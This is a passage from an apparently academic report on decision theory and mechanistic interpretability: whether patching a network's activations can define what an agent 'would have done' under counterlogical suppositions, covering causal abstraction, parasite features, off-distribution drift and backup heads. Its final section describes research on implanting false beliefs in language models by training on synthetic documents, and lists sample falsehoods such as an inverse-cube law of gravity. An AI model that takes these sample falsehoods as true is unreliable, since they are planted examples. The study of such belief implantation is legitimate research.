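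Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and ask what gives meaning to the states in between. Their account therefore doesn't answer this question for the calculators, which differ only in their outputs. A decision problem can supply some of the missing meaning, because the agent's outputs are acts with known payoffs.

The account is more useful in the case of the economy. Early theories of implementation required only that the system's states could be mapped onto the algorithm's states in the same sequence. Critics objected that almost anything would then implement almost any computation. Causal abstraction also requires the system to respond correctly to interventions. If a stretch of economic history happened to match one run of the agent's procedure, the economy would still fail this test unless it would also have matched the procedure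 on other inputs.

This requirement rules out coincidences but not contrived maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if maps are unrestricted, it rules out almost nothing for neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest judging a map partly by how well it predicts behaviour on new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child has learned a general algorithm for this, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A map contrived to fit known cases gives no reason to expect this success.

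They add that good explanations depend on people's goals, and that the maps suitable for brains may differ from those suitable for artificial networks. This makes the choice of map less arbitrary than MacAskill suggests. But for FDT, whether two systems run the same computation would still depend partly on interpretation, and an agent deciding whether to cooperate may have no particular explanatory goal.

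### Players that act alike but compute differently

Two circuits from the same paper can serve as players in a twin prisoner's dilemma. Each receives two pairs of bits and outputs 1 if the bits match in both pairs or in neither. Suppose the players receive the same bits and cooperate when the output is 1. The first circuit compares the two bits in each pair, then compares the two results. The second also compares the bits in the first pair but never uses the result, because another component computes the output from all four bits at once.

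The players make the same move on all 16 possible inputs. But flipping the first circuit's result for the first pair changes its move, while flipping the second circuit's result for that pair has no effect on its move. A patching test would therefore show that they work differently.

A permissive enough translation can still find the first algorithm in the second circuit. Checking whether the second circuit's two internal values agree recovers the missing comparison of the second pair. Setting the first comparison to "match" translates into setting the unused value to "match" and replacing the other component with one that compares only the last two bits. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that many people would deny that the second circuit really runs the first one's algorithm.

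FDT can probably ignore this difference. Both circuits implement a coarser algorithm that maps the four bits directly to a move, and FDT sets only the move. A single node can then represent both players, and FDT cooperates. If the agent required every internal step to match, it would give the players separate nodes and defect.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that if two methods of prediction always give the same predictions, it should not matter which one the predictor used. This principle also favours ignoring internal steps, and the essay argues that FDT violates it. Suppose having a certain gene predicts two-boxing, and lacking it predicts one-boxing, with 99.9% accuracy. One predictor fills the box for people without the gene. Another runs simulations that are also right 99.9% of the time and go wrong only for people whose gene and choice do not match. The two methods always agree,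 yet according to the essay, FDT recommends two-boxing with the first predictor and one-boxing with the second.

A defender replied that FDT recommends taking two boxes in both cases. The simulation is wrong whenever a person's choice doesn't match their gene, so a different choice would not have changed the prediction.

Interventions can distinguish this "simulation" from a real one. If the transparent box held $2,000,000, a sensible agent would take both boxes. A real simulation's output would change too, while the result of a gene test would stay the same. If the second predictor's output still follows the gene after such changes, the predictor does not implement the agent's decision function. The coarser test can therefore ignore how two systems reach their answers and still exclude a correlated gene, provided that it covers inputs beyond the one in the game.

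### Players that share part of a circuit

Most pairs of agents fall somewhere between exact twins and unrelated systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without eliminating it. Their graph of Newcomb's problem allows for this with a separate variable for whether the prediction is accurate.

The same idea gives FDT a way to use a degree of dependence in the prisoner's dilemma. Let d be the probability that the other player's move follows the agent's. Otherwise the other player cooperates with some fixed probability q. With the same payoffs as before (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 otherwise),

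EU(cooperate) = 2d + (1 − d) × 2q

EU(defect) = d + (1 − d) × (2q + 1).

The difference is 2d − 1, so the agent should cooperate if d is greater than one half, whatever q is. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding gain from taking one box is $1,000,000 × d − $1,000, which is positive when d is greater than 0.001.

These calculations also weaken another of MacAskill's objections. He imagines gradually making a physical process more like an agent that predicts choices. If dependence is all or nothing, some tiny change in the process must raise the value of one-boxing by nearly a million dollars. If dependence comes in degrees, the value rises gradually. The recommended choice still changes at some point, but the two options have equal expected value there, as in any theory that maximises expected value.

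*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that d cannot depend on irrelevant similarities, such as telling the same jokes. The value of d also cannot be the rate at which the players' decisions agree, because FDT is supposed to ignore mere correlation. In the twin dilemma, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4 against the opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. If the opponent instead always cooperates, an agent that cooperates in 80% of games agrees with it just as often, but FDT should defect because nothing the agent does affects the opponent's move.

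The share of a circuit that two networks have in common also does not show whether they run the same computation, because they could have identical weights except for a final step that reverses one network's move. Interchange-intervention accuracy is more promising, because it could test how well both networks match a common algorithm when a researcher changes their internal values. But it is an average over many inputs, so two networks with high scores could still choose different moves in the particular game being analyzed.

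Suppose that two networks share a circuit that computes a value V. The first cooperates whenever V is 1. The second cooperates only if V is 1 and a check of its own also passes, to which the first network assigns probability 0.7. Setting V to 1 gives the first network an expected payoff of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. Setting it to 0 makes both defect, for a payoff of 1, so on this calculation the first network should cooperate. For any particular input, the check either passes or fails, so the second network's move either depends on V or does not. The 0.7 expresses uncertainty about which of these is true and does not require a notion of partial dependence.

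This calculation assumed that the first network sets V. If it sets only its own final move, the second network's move stays the same and defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating. "Suppose the first network had defected" does not specify whether to change V or only the move. FDT refers to the output of the agent's decision function, but when agents share only part of a circuit, someone still has to decide whether that function ends at V or at the move.

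### Intervening on a policy

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show how much depends on what an intervention changes. A *mechanised causal graph* gives every ordinary variable a second variable that determines how it responds to its causes. For a decision, the second variable is the agent's policy. In their twin prisoner's dilemma, the same source code compiles into a policy for each player, and "intervening on the policy" has two meanings:

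- Under the *physical* reading, the intervention changes the result of compiling one player's code. The shared source code explains why the policies normally agree, but the twin's policy stays the same.
- Under the *logical* reading, it changes how the source code compiles everywhere, so the twin's policy changes too.

An agent that chooses the policy with the best expected result will defect under the physical reading and cooperate under the logical one. MacDermott and colleagues call the first agent an updateless causal decision theorist, and the second is their version of FDT. Both take one box in Newcomb's problem, even when both boxes are transparent, because the prediction depends on the agent's policy in the ordinary causal sense. So an agent that chooses policies may not need logical dependence if a predictor inspected it beforehand, but it does need it when another system computes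 the same function without inspecting the agent.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could in principle discover the effects of a physical change of policy by randomly assigning policies to similar agents and recording how they fare. No such experiment is known for a logical change. They suggest that an updateless version of EDT might be an adequate substitute for FDT. This version also cooperates with the twin, but it conditions on the policy instead of intervening on it, so it can rely on observed correlations. It seems to differ from FDT only in problems such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers regard as poorly defined. But because it relies on correlations, it doesn't distinguish a gene from a simulation as FDT's defenders want.

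Neural networks make part of the missing experiment possible. If two copies of a network play each other and a researcher patches only one, the other moves as it would have anyway, which is the physical reading. To get the logical reading, the researcher must patch both copies and record the payoffs. The same patch works in exact copies, but networks that compute the function differently each need their own alignment map to show which state to overwrite and with what. The researcher must also know in advance which systems to include, although that is much of what the experiment was supposed to reveal. Any system left out keeps its original behaviour, as it would in a CDT counterfactual.

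## Whether the network picks out one counterfactual

Several alignment maps for the same network may pass every patching test but require different edits. If so, the network alone does not determine what the agent would have done if the digit had been different.

### A bet with two answers

In an example constructed for this report, an agent plays counterlogical muggings on many digits of pi. Each time, the predictor tells the agent either that the digit is 0 or that it is 1, and the claim may be false. The agent also calculates the digit itself, and it pays its dollar only if the predictor's claim and its own calculation are both 0. At one layer, its network's state is a pair (d, s), where d is the calculated digit and s is the digit the predictor named. All four pairs occur on ordinary inputs.

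Two algorithms describe this agent equally well:

- The *claim algorithm* has a variable D for the digit and a variable S for the predictor's claim. It pays if both are 0.
- The *truth algorithm* has the same D and a variable T for whether the claim is true. It pays if D is 0 and the claim is true.

Together, d and s determine T, and d and T determine s, so each algorithm has an exact alignment map to the network's state. Each algorithm passes all 32 of its patching tests (16 ordered pairs of states, with two variables to swap in each).

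Now suppose the digit is 1. To decide whether to hand over the 2 dollars, the predictor runs a copy of the agent, tells it the digit is 0, and overwrites D with 0. Before the edit, the state is (1, 0). The claim algorithm's map leaves the claim unchanged, so the state becomes (0, 0) and the copy pays. The truth algorithm's map keeps the claim false, so the state becomes (0, 1) and the copy refuses. The agent gets 2 dollars under the first map and nothing under the second.

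Most people would probably choose the claim algorithm, because a different digit should not change what the predictor said. But they would rely on their understanding of the bet, which the patching tests do not include.

Two maps for the *same* algorithm could not disagree in this way on a case that both had passed, because the algorithm fixes the correct output. They could disagree only on an edit that nobody has tested.

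### Why almost any algorithm can fit

With no limit on the alignment map, this ambiguity is extreme. In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
2. Different inputs never lead to the same state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that would make the network produce it.
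4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interchange interventions. For a single layer, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The network reaches only countably many states on ordinary inputs. The map gives each one a new list of coordinates, chosen so that any single coordinate identifies the whole state. There are more than enough real numbers for this.
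2. Patching takes some coordinates from the source run and the rest from the base run. The mixture reveals both inputs, and therefore the output that the algorithm would give.
3. The map has to turn this mixture back into a state of the network. Whoever builds the map can choose any unused state that produces the required output.
4. Assumption 3 guarantees at least one such state. Small changes to it leave the output the same, so there are uncountably many, and every mixture can have its own.

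Without an edit, translating a state into the new coordinates and back leaves it unchanged, so the network behaves normally. After an edit, the map computes the algorithm's result, and the network only outputs it.

A predictor with unrestricted maps could therefore get whichever answer it wanted. It could write two algorithms that differ when D is set to 0, so that one pays and the other refuses. As long as both match the network on ordinary inputs, the theorem guarantees that each has a map that passes.

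The proof does not show that anyone could find these maps, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train them. They used reversible neural networks, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs, as alignment maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations worked less well at the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but the reversible networks gave a nearly perfect IIA at every layer. The IIA also exceeded 80% when the networks being studied were untrained and had random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first object, the IIA stayed at about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the activations did seem to contain the object's identity.

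They also used a language task called *indirect object identification*. A sentence names two people and begins to say that one gave something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. The algorithm stores whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. In randomly initialised Pythia language models of four sizes, the reversible maps reached an IIA of 100%. These models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. However, the search failed for one of five versions of the largest model, possibly because the map was poorly trained.

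Simpler maps became more accurate during training. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect even before training began and remained so throughout. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. This suggests that simple maps track something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find that interpretation intuitive but say they cannot justify it formally. They call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Allowing only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, but without that limit there is no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity.

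### Many explanations of a tiny network

Ambiguity can arise even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested only two algorithms, but found 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also started from the network and found 85 parts that could compute XOR alone. Each part could be consistently read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average.

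The median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so large models that learn many tasks might be less ambiguous than these results suggest. However, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that classified images of digits.

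Many of these matches locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This is harmless to a predictor whose edit is among the tests, because the outputs agree, but it makes a successful edit poor evidence of where a network stores something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* shows this with Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text. Earlier work had picked out 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and simple edits there worked much better than at random heads. When the researchers optimised the edits, 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, the single edit made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did.

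Using more kinds of test can narrow the choice. In another toy network, two subnetworks behaved alike on ordinary, noisy and unusual inputs. Interventions on single neurons slightly favoured one of them, and swapping whole subnetworks between runs clearly favoured it. But variants of the favoured subnetwork with the same neurons and different connections still tied.

Méloux and colleagues note that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But if a predictor's payout depends on the result of an edit, all the acceptable explanations must at least agree about that result.

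### Two inputs that always agree

An abstraction can also pass when it attributes the output to the wrong part of a network. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output. In a version with explicit formulas, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are both 0 or both 1. The network copies them into two neurons, A = x₁ and B = x₂, and outputs Y = A, so x₂ has no effect on the output. A proposed algorithm has one inner variable, Z = x₂, and outputs Y = Z. The map takes the value of Z from B.

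This algorithm passes if a researcher is allowed to carry out "set Z to 1" by setting both A and B to 1. On the input (0, 0), the algorithm and the network then both output 1, and B holds the 1 that the map requires. The remaining cases work the same way. But on the input (0, 1), which never occurs, the algorithm would output 1 and the network would output 0.

The researcher could expose the mistake by setting B alone, which would leave the output unchanged. But someone could then read Z from A and still describe it as a copy of x₂. Patching A gives the expected output every time, and no input that occurs shows that the description is wrong.

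A commenter on the puzzle objected that causal models always need assumptions about their inputs. Given any abstraction, one can construct a network that behaves as before on every input considered so far but differently on a new one. The author agreed and found this unsurprising, but said the puzzle was meant to show that an abstraction can misdescribe how a model works even on the inputs that do occur. Another commenter suggested adding the explicit condition "x₁ = x₂" to the explanation. The author replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct without making it a good account of the mechanism.

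In mathematics, such a condition can hold necessarily. Suppose an agent calculates a digit of pi by two different formulas, and only the first result affects its choice. The formulas give the same result for every input, so a researcher cannot tell from ordinary behaviour which result matters. The researcher can find out only by editing one result and leaving the other unchanged, which puts the network in a state that no correct calculation could produce.

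### What counts as setting a variable

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) raises a more general worry about interventions. In its opening dialogue, Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia says that A causes B and predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that fixes B at 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries something else and gets the result she predicted, she takes this as proof that she was right.

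Her prediction could not have failed, because she accepts an action as the right intervention only when its result matches her model. By this circular standard, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues list four properties one might want in a rule for matching actions to interventions, and prove that any rule with all four is circular. They describe five rules that avoid the circularity, each lacking at least one of the properties. An experiment can therefore refute a causal model only given assumptions about which actions count as which interventions.

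Someone who edits a network knows exactly which numbers have changed, so Omar's difficulty does not arise in quite the same way. But the alignment map still determines whether the change counts as setting the digit to 0, and distributed alignment search chooses the map that makes the network's outputs best match the algorithm's. Testing the finished map on new pairs of inputs avoids this circularity, because a mismatch is then evidence against the map. A predictor that instead readjusted its map after every mismatch would be reasoning as Sofia does.

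### Allowing only linear maps

The most common remedy is to limit alignment maps to rotations or other linear functions, which are too simple to hold the lookup table in the proof. Some evidence suggests that this limit suits language models. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, as of 2025 nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so.

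The bet still has two answers when only linear maps are allowed. Suppose the network stores d and s as ordinary numbers and pays only when both are within ½ of 0. The truth algorithm can use the difference s − d in place of T, since the claim is true when the difference is 0. The map from (d, s) to (d, s − d) is linear and invertible, and it passes all 32 tests. Setting D to 0 in the state (1, 0) keeps the difference at −1 and gives (0, −1), so the agent refuses. The original version of distributed alignment search could not have found this map, because it is not a rotation. No ordinary input produces the state (0, −1), which is a reason to distrust the edit.

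Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a similar problem in real language models. Their first example is an imaginary model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, with an added neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so adding it doesn't change the model's behavior. But a linear map can combine the neuron's direction with the direction that makes a verb plural. Patching along the combined direction then makes it look as if feminine subjects take plural verbs. They call this a *parasite feature*, and prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

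A rotation followed by a small linear adjustment in two dimensions then made Pythia-1b appear to follow this invented rule of grammar. The other experiment is closer to a counterlogical. Llama-3.1-8B correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91, which involves carrying a 1. Replacing "carry" with "don't carry" should give 81, and the trained map reliably produced such answers. This edit seemed to show what the model would do if 7 and 4 did not add up to more than 9.

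But the model hardly seems to use the dimensions this map found. Removing them only reduced its accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. One direction separated sums that need a carry from those that don't, and an unrelated direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. The same method could link the carry to changes other than 10. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have a real carry variable, perhaps a non-linear one, but the edit does not show what would happen if that variable were different.

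A predictor could check for this by looking at where the inputs lie on the map. When the researchers mapped ordinary number agreement, the singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. With the parasite features, all the inputs lay in a region where the edit changed nothing, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that changed the output. Rejecting maps like the one for the parasite features would help with the sum, but not with the bet, where both algorithms describe the agent exactly.

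### Simplicity and new inputs

One could also accept complex maps but penalise them. This would exclude the map in the proof, which needs an entry for every mixture of states. Researchers who train readouts on activations have long faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They have proposed several measures of it but have not settled on one. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation should be rejected merely because it involves one more node than its rival, and in their experiments, preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one.

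In the bet, choosing the simplest map makes the answer depend on which variables the network stores. If one neuron stores d and another stores s, the claim algorithm has the simpler map. The truth algorithm has the simpler map in a second network that behaves identically but stores d and whether the claim is true. The predictor would then pay one agent and not the other, although they act alike in every situation they could meet. Someone who thinks counterfactuals should depend on an agent's internal workings may accept this, but an advocate of FDT who cares only about which function the agent computes would find it harder to accept.

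Success on new inputs is a better test of the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained. When they trained and tested the maps on different names, even a complex map failed on the randomly initialised language model, as a map that had only memorised particular names would. On the trained model, a complex map was still perfect and a linear one did reasonably well. The test therefore separates a model that has learned the task from one that has not.

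It does not always separate two algorithms for the same task. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used two formulas that are logically equivalent:

- (p and q) or (q and r)
- q and (p or r)

They trained one network to use the first formula and another to use the second. With linear maps, each network matched its own formula perfectly, but IIA for the formula it wasn't trained to use was about 75% for one network and 65% for the other. With complex maps, this difference almost vanished, even though they measured IIA on inputs not used to train the maps. In the bet with two answers, the 32 tests cover every state the network can reach at that layer, so there are no new inputs to try.

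*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends further safeguards, such as giving each variable its own separate components and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem of contrived maps but don't eliminate it. Both algorithms in the bet pass when D and the other variable change together. Requiring separate neurons for each variable would rule out one of them, but it would also rule out the "p and q" network described earlier, which spreads both of its variables over both neurons.

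### Using the agent's own map

How the agent's later layers use a state might supply a map that defines what counts as changing the digit, but in the bet it doesn't favor either algorithm. Those layers check only whether the state is (0, 0), and both algorithms describe that check correctly. The earlier layers could distinguish the algorithms. If they read the claim from the prompt without using the digit, that is a reason to leave the claim alone when the digit changes. But the predictor would then be relying on the network's wiring as well as its response to patching, and it would need a justified way to divide the earlier layers into variables.

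The idea works better for an agent that edits its own world model. Part of the agent carries out the edit, so there is a fact about which state it writes when it supposes that a digit is 0, and nobody outside has to choose a map. To use the same map, a predictor could ask the agent to suppose that the digit is 0 and record how its activations change. The experiments by Steele and colleagues on real and supposed colours make this somewhat plausible for everyday facts.

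This would give each agent a definite counterfactual, which could differ between agents. Two agents could behave identically in every real bet but hold different things fixed when they suppose a different digit. One might keep the predictor's words the same, while the other keeps the fact that those words are false. If asked what they would have done had the digit been 0, the first would say it would have paid, and the second would say it would have refused.

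## Whether an edited network still behaves as it would naturally

Even after a predictor has chosen an alignment map, the proposal depends on the later layers processing the patched state as they would a normal one. The network still produces an output from an off-distribution state, but it was never trained to make that output sensible.

Counterlogicals make it hard to avoid states that no ordinary input produces. At some layer, a network may hold both a question, such as "what is the nth binary digit of pi?", and its answer. If the network calculates correctly, n and the digit always match, so no ordinary input produces a state with this n and the wrong digit. A coin flip doesn't have this problem, because heads and tails can both occur in otherwise identical circumstances. Inserting a false digit avoids the problem only at a layer that has kept the digit and dropped n. The later layers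 of Llama-3.1-8B may come close to this when the model does addition, since they seem to work from the sum and not from the two numbers being added. Interpretability papers do not discuss counterlogicals, but many of their findings about patched states apply here.

### How far patched states drift

Drift is common even when the supposition is ordinary. Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited states for three methods: adding the average difference between two kinds of input, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and a version of DAS. They measured the drift with *Earth Mover's Distance* (EMD), which treats each set of states as a heap of earth and finds the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. They subtracted the EMD of the natural states compared with themselves. All three methods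 moved states away from the natural ones, even where the edits changed behaviour as intended.

Whether such drift is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Grant and colleagues give a simple example of harmless drift, in which a layer receives two numbers, a and b, and computes a − b and 2a − 2b. Adding 1 to both a and b leaves both results unchanged, even if the network never produces the new pair on its own. A claim about the layer's output would still hold after this edit, but a claim about what a single weight contributes might not, because each weight now multiplies a different number.

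Drift can also be harmless when the later layers don't use the unusual part of a state. For example, they might use only the sign of a variable whose size normally rises and falls with a second variable. Patching can then produce a size that never naturally occurs with that value of the second variable, and the output will still be right. Similarly, a wrong digit next to an unchanged n would be harmless if the later layers used only the digit.

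Harmful drift works through parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave switched off. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a state consists of four numbers (a, b, c, d), from which three neurons compute

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − d).

The network answers A if its three neurons' outputs add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Two natural states lead to A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two lead to B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron outputs 0 for all four. To change an answer from B to A, a researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two neurons still output 0, but the third now outputs 0.5, so the network answers A. The edit therefore produces the expected answer by activating a neuron that is inactive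 in both natural A states.

Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, which depends partly on a context value. After the edit, the network answers C when that value exceeds 0.75, although no natural state leads to C when the value is below 1. They point out that nobody could check every context. A predictor might therefore test its edit on thousands of ordinary prompts and still get a misleading answer on the prompt that contains the bet.

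Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the DAS training objective. The term penalises the patched state for being far from the average of the natural states that have the variable values the edit is supposed to produce. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this term instead of the usual objective reduced the EMD from 0.043 to 0.024, while IIA barely changed (98.1% and 97.7%). The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training. But the term discourages both harmful and harmless drift, because Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. They also describe their test settings as narrow and simple.

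The remedy also needs natural examples of the intended state to average. There are none if the algorithm has variables for both n and the digit, because no natural state combines this n with the false digit. If the algorithm has a variable only for the digit, the examples come from other values of n.

### Edits through a dormant direction

In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an illusion that arises when researchers patch a subspace of the activations, as DAS does. The subspace in these cases combines a direction that later layers ignore with a *dormant* direction, which could affect the output but doesn't vary between inputs.

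A made-up layer with two numbers shows how this can happen. The first number is 1 when the digit is 1 and −1 when the digit is 0, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, but it is 0 on every natural input, so swapping either number between runs doesn't change the output. If the base state is (1, 0) and the source state is (−1, 0), patching only the diagonal direction, in which both numbers change by the same amount, gives (0, −1). The second number is no longer 0, and the later layers respond to it. The diagonal therefore seems to store a digit that the network uses, even though the network never uses the digit.

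This resembles a parasite feature, except that the direction controlling the output never varies naturally. Grant and colleagues note that any movement along such a direction is off-distribution by definition. They recommend reporting any neurons that an edit newly activates, and projecting edited states back towards natural ones. In their example with four numbers, moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states silences the third neuron, and the network no longer outputs A.

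However, this second safeguard could undo the supposition when the digit is false. Every natural state that holds this n has the true digit, so projecting onto those states would restore it.

### Copies, backups and counterweights

An edit can also mislead by changing too little. In an example from the philosophy of causation, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks arrive together, and either alone would have shattered it. Removing either throw alone makes no difference, so testing one throw at a time suggests that neither broke the bottle. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses this example to argue that patching one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. In a related case, *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed.

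Suppose an agent in counterlogical mugging calculates the digit twice and refuses to pay if either result is 1. When the digit is 1, both results are 1, so overwriting only one of them with a 0 doesn't change the refusal, and neither calculation appears to matter. The opposite test shows that both do. When the digit is 0 and the agent would pay, overwriting either result with a 1 makes it refuse. Mueller therefore recommends using both kinds of test.

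When Mueller wrote, nobody had shown that large language models contain simultaneous, fully sufficient causes, though Yudin's spare copies of a sum have since come fairly close. Well-known examples of preemption already existed. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help supply the recipient's name in indirect object identification. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's margin in favour of the right name from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

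Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They remove the main heads first, then look for components whose importance has grown. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. It did not find these backups when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage.

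It is tempting to describe this as the network repairing itself, which would mean that a patched run shows how a damaged network behaves. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. They asked four language models to judge whether statements were true, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied it. A dose λ of 1 leaves the signal at its normal value, −1 replaces it with the value from a matching statement of the opposite kind, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution that a later component makes to the verdict is then roughly

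E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. If γ is negative, the component is a *counterweight*. It opposes the main neurons during normal operation, and its opposition fades as their signal does.

Of the 81 later components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. On this account, intervening doesn't activate any new mechanism. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the task with names followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

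This helps the proposal, within limits. If the compensation is part of how the network always works, it belongs in the counterfactual, and a predictor that patches in a natural value can allow it to happen. But Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1, because the response levels off beyond full reversal. Their claim therefore doesn't cover the edits that wrote new sums into Llama at ten times their natural size.

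Even after every copy of a value has been found, editing them together is still a problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves that the effects of patching components one by one need not predict the effect of patching them jointly, because interactions can arise in every subset. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this problem for an idealised class of cubic interactions. Where the connection between sites is linear apart from a constant, patching single sites cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of the class with two sites, and 71% with five. In tests on real activations, patching single sites always detected at least some of the interaction it was predicted to miss. However, in 171 of 185 cases, the mean square of that interaction was more than ten times as large when both sites changed as when only one did. Yudin's attempt to edit a sum at five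 layers at once mostly failed, which shows that editing copies together is difficult in practice too.

### Teaching a network a falsehood

Training offers another way to change every copy. A researcher can train a network on text in which a falsehood is true and let the training process decide which weights to change. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply language models come to believe falsehoods implanted in this way. They used 24 false facts of four kinds:

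- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group
- events before that date, such as a golfer's supposed refusal to join a new league
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and AlphaEdit, which directly changes particular weights to replace one association with another.

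Slocum and colleagues tested whether each model used the false fact in practical tasks and rough estimates, whether it still asserted the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. AlphaEdit did badly on all of these tests, and often implanted one consequence of a fact without the rest. Prompted models used the facts but tended to abandon them in a four-turn debate, while trained models usually kept asserting them and often produced counterarguments.

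The egregious facts were the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a separate test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained readouts to find a direction separating truth from falsehood. The readouts identified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. These results do not prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, since the readouts may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents. One readout also relied on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have stored some of these falsehoods somewhat like suppositions.

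The results partly support the idea that a false digit of pi would change other mathematics too. Each false world needed a detailed description, partly because the false fact alone did not determine what else should change. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the length of Earth's year might change, or something else might preserve it. Someone had to decide which, just as someone would have to decide which other results change along with a digit of pi. The falsehoods that conflicted with the most existing knowledge were also the hardest to implant.

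But an implanted falsehood creates a conflict for a network only if it contradicts something the network knows or works out, and a network neither knows nor works out most of mathematics. A model has probably never seen a very distant digit of pi, so a false value might be as easy to implant as a plausible news story. The belief would become brittle only if the model could calculate the digit and did so. More reasoning does not guarantee that a model will find such a conflict. When Slocum and colleagues made trained versions of Qwen3-32B think for longer about six implanted facts, two of them egregious, the extra thinking had little effect on the models' belief in them. But gravity is an empirical matter, and a model may be harder to mislead about a sum it can check.

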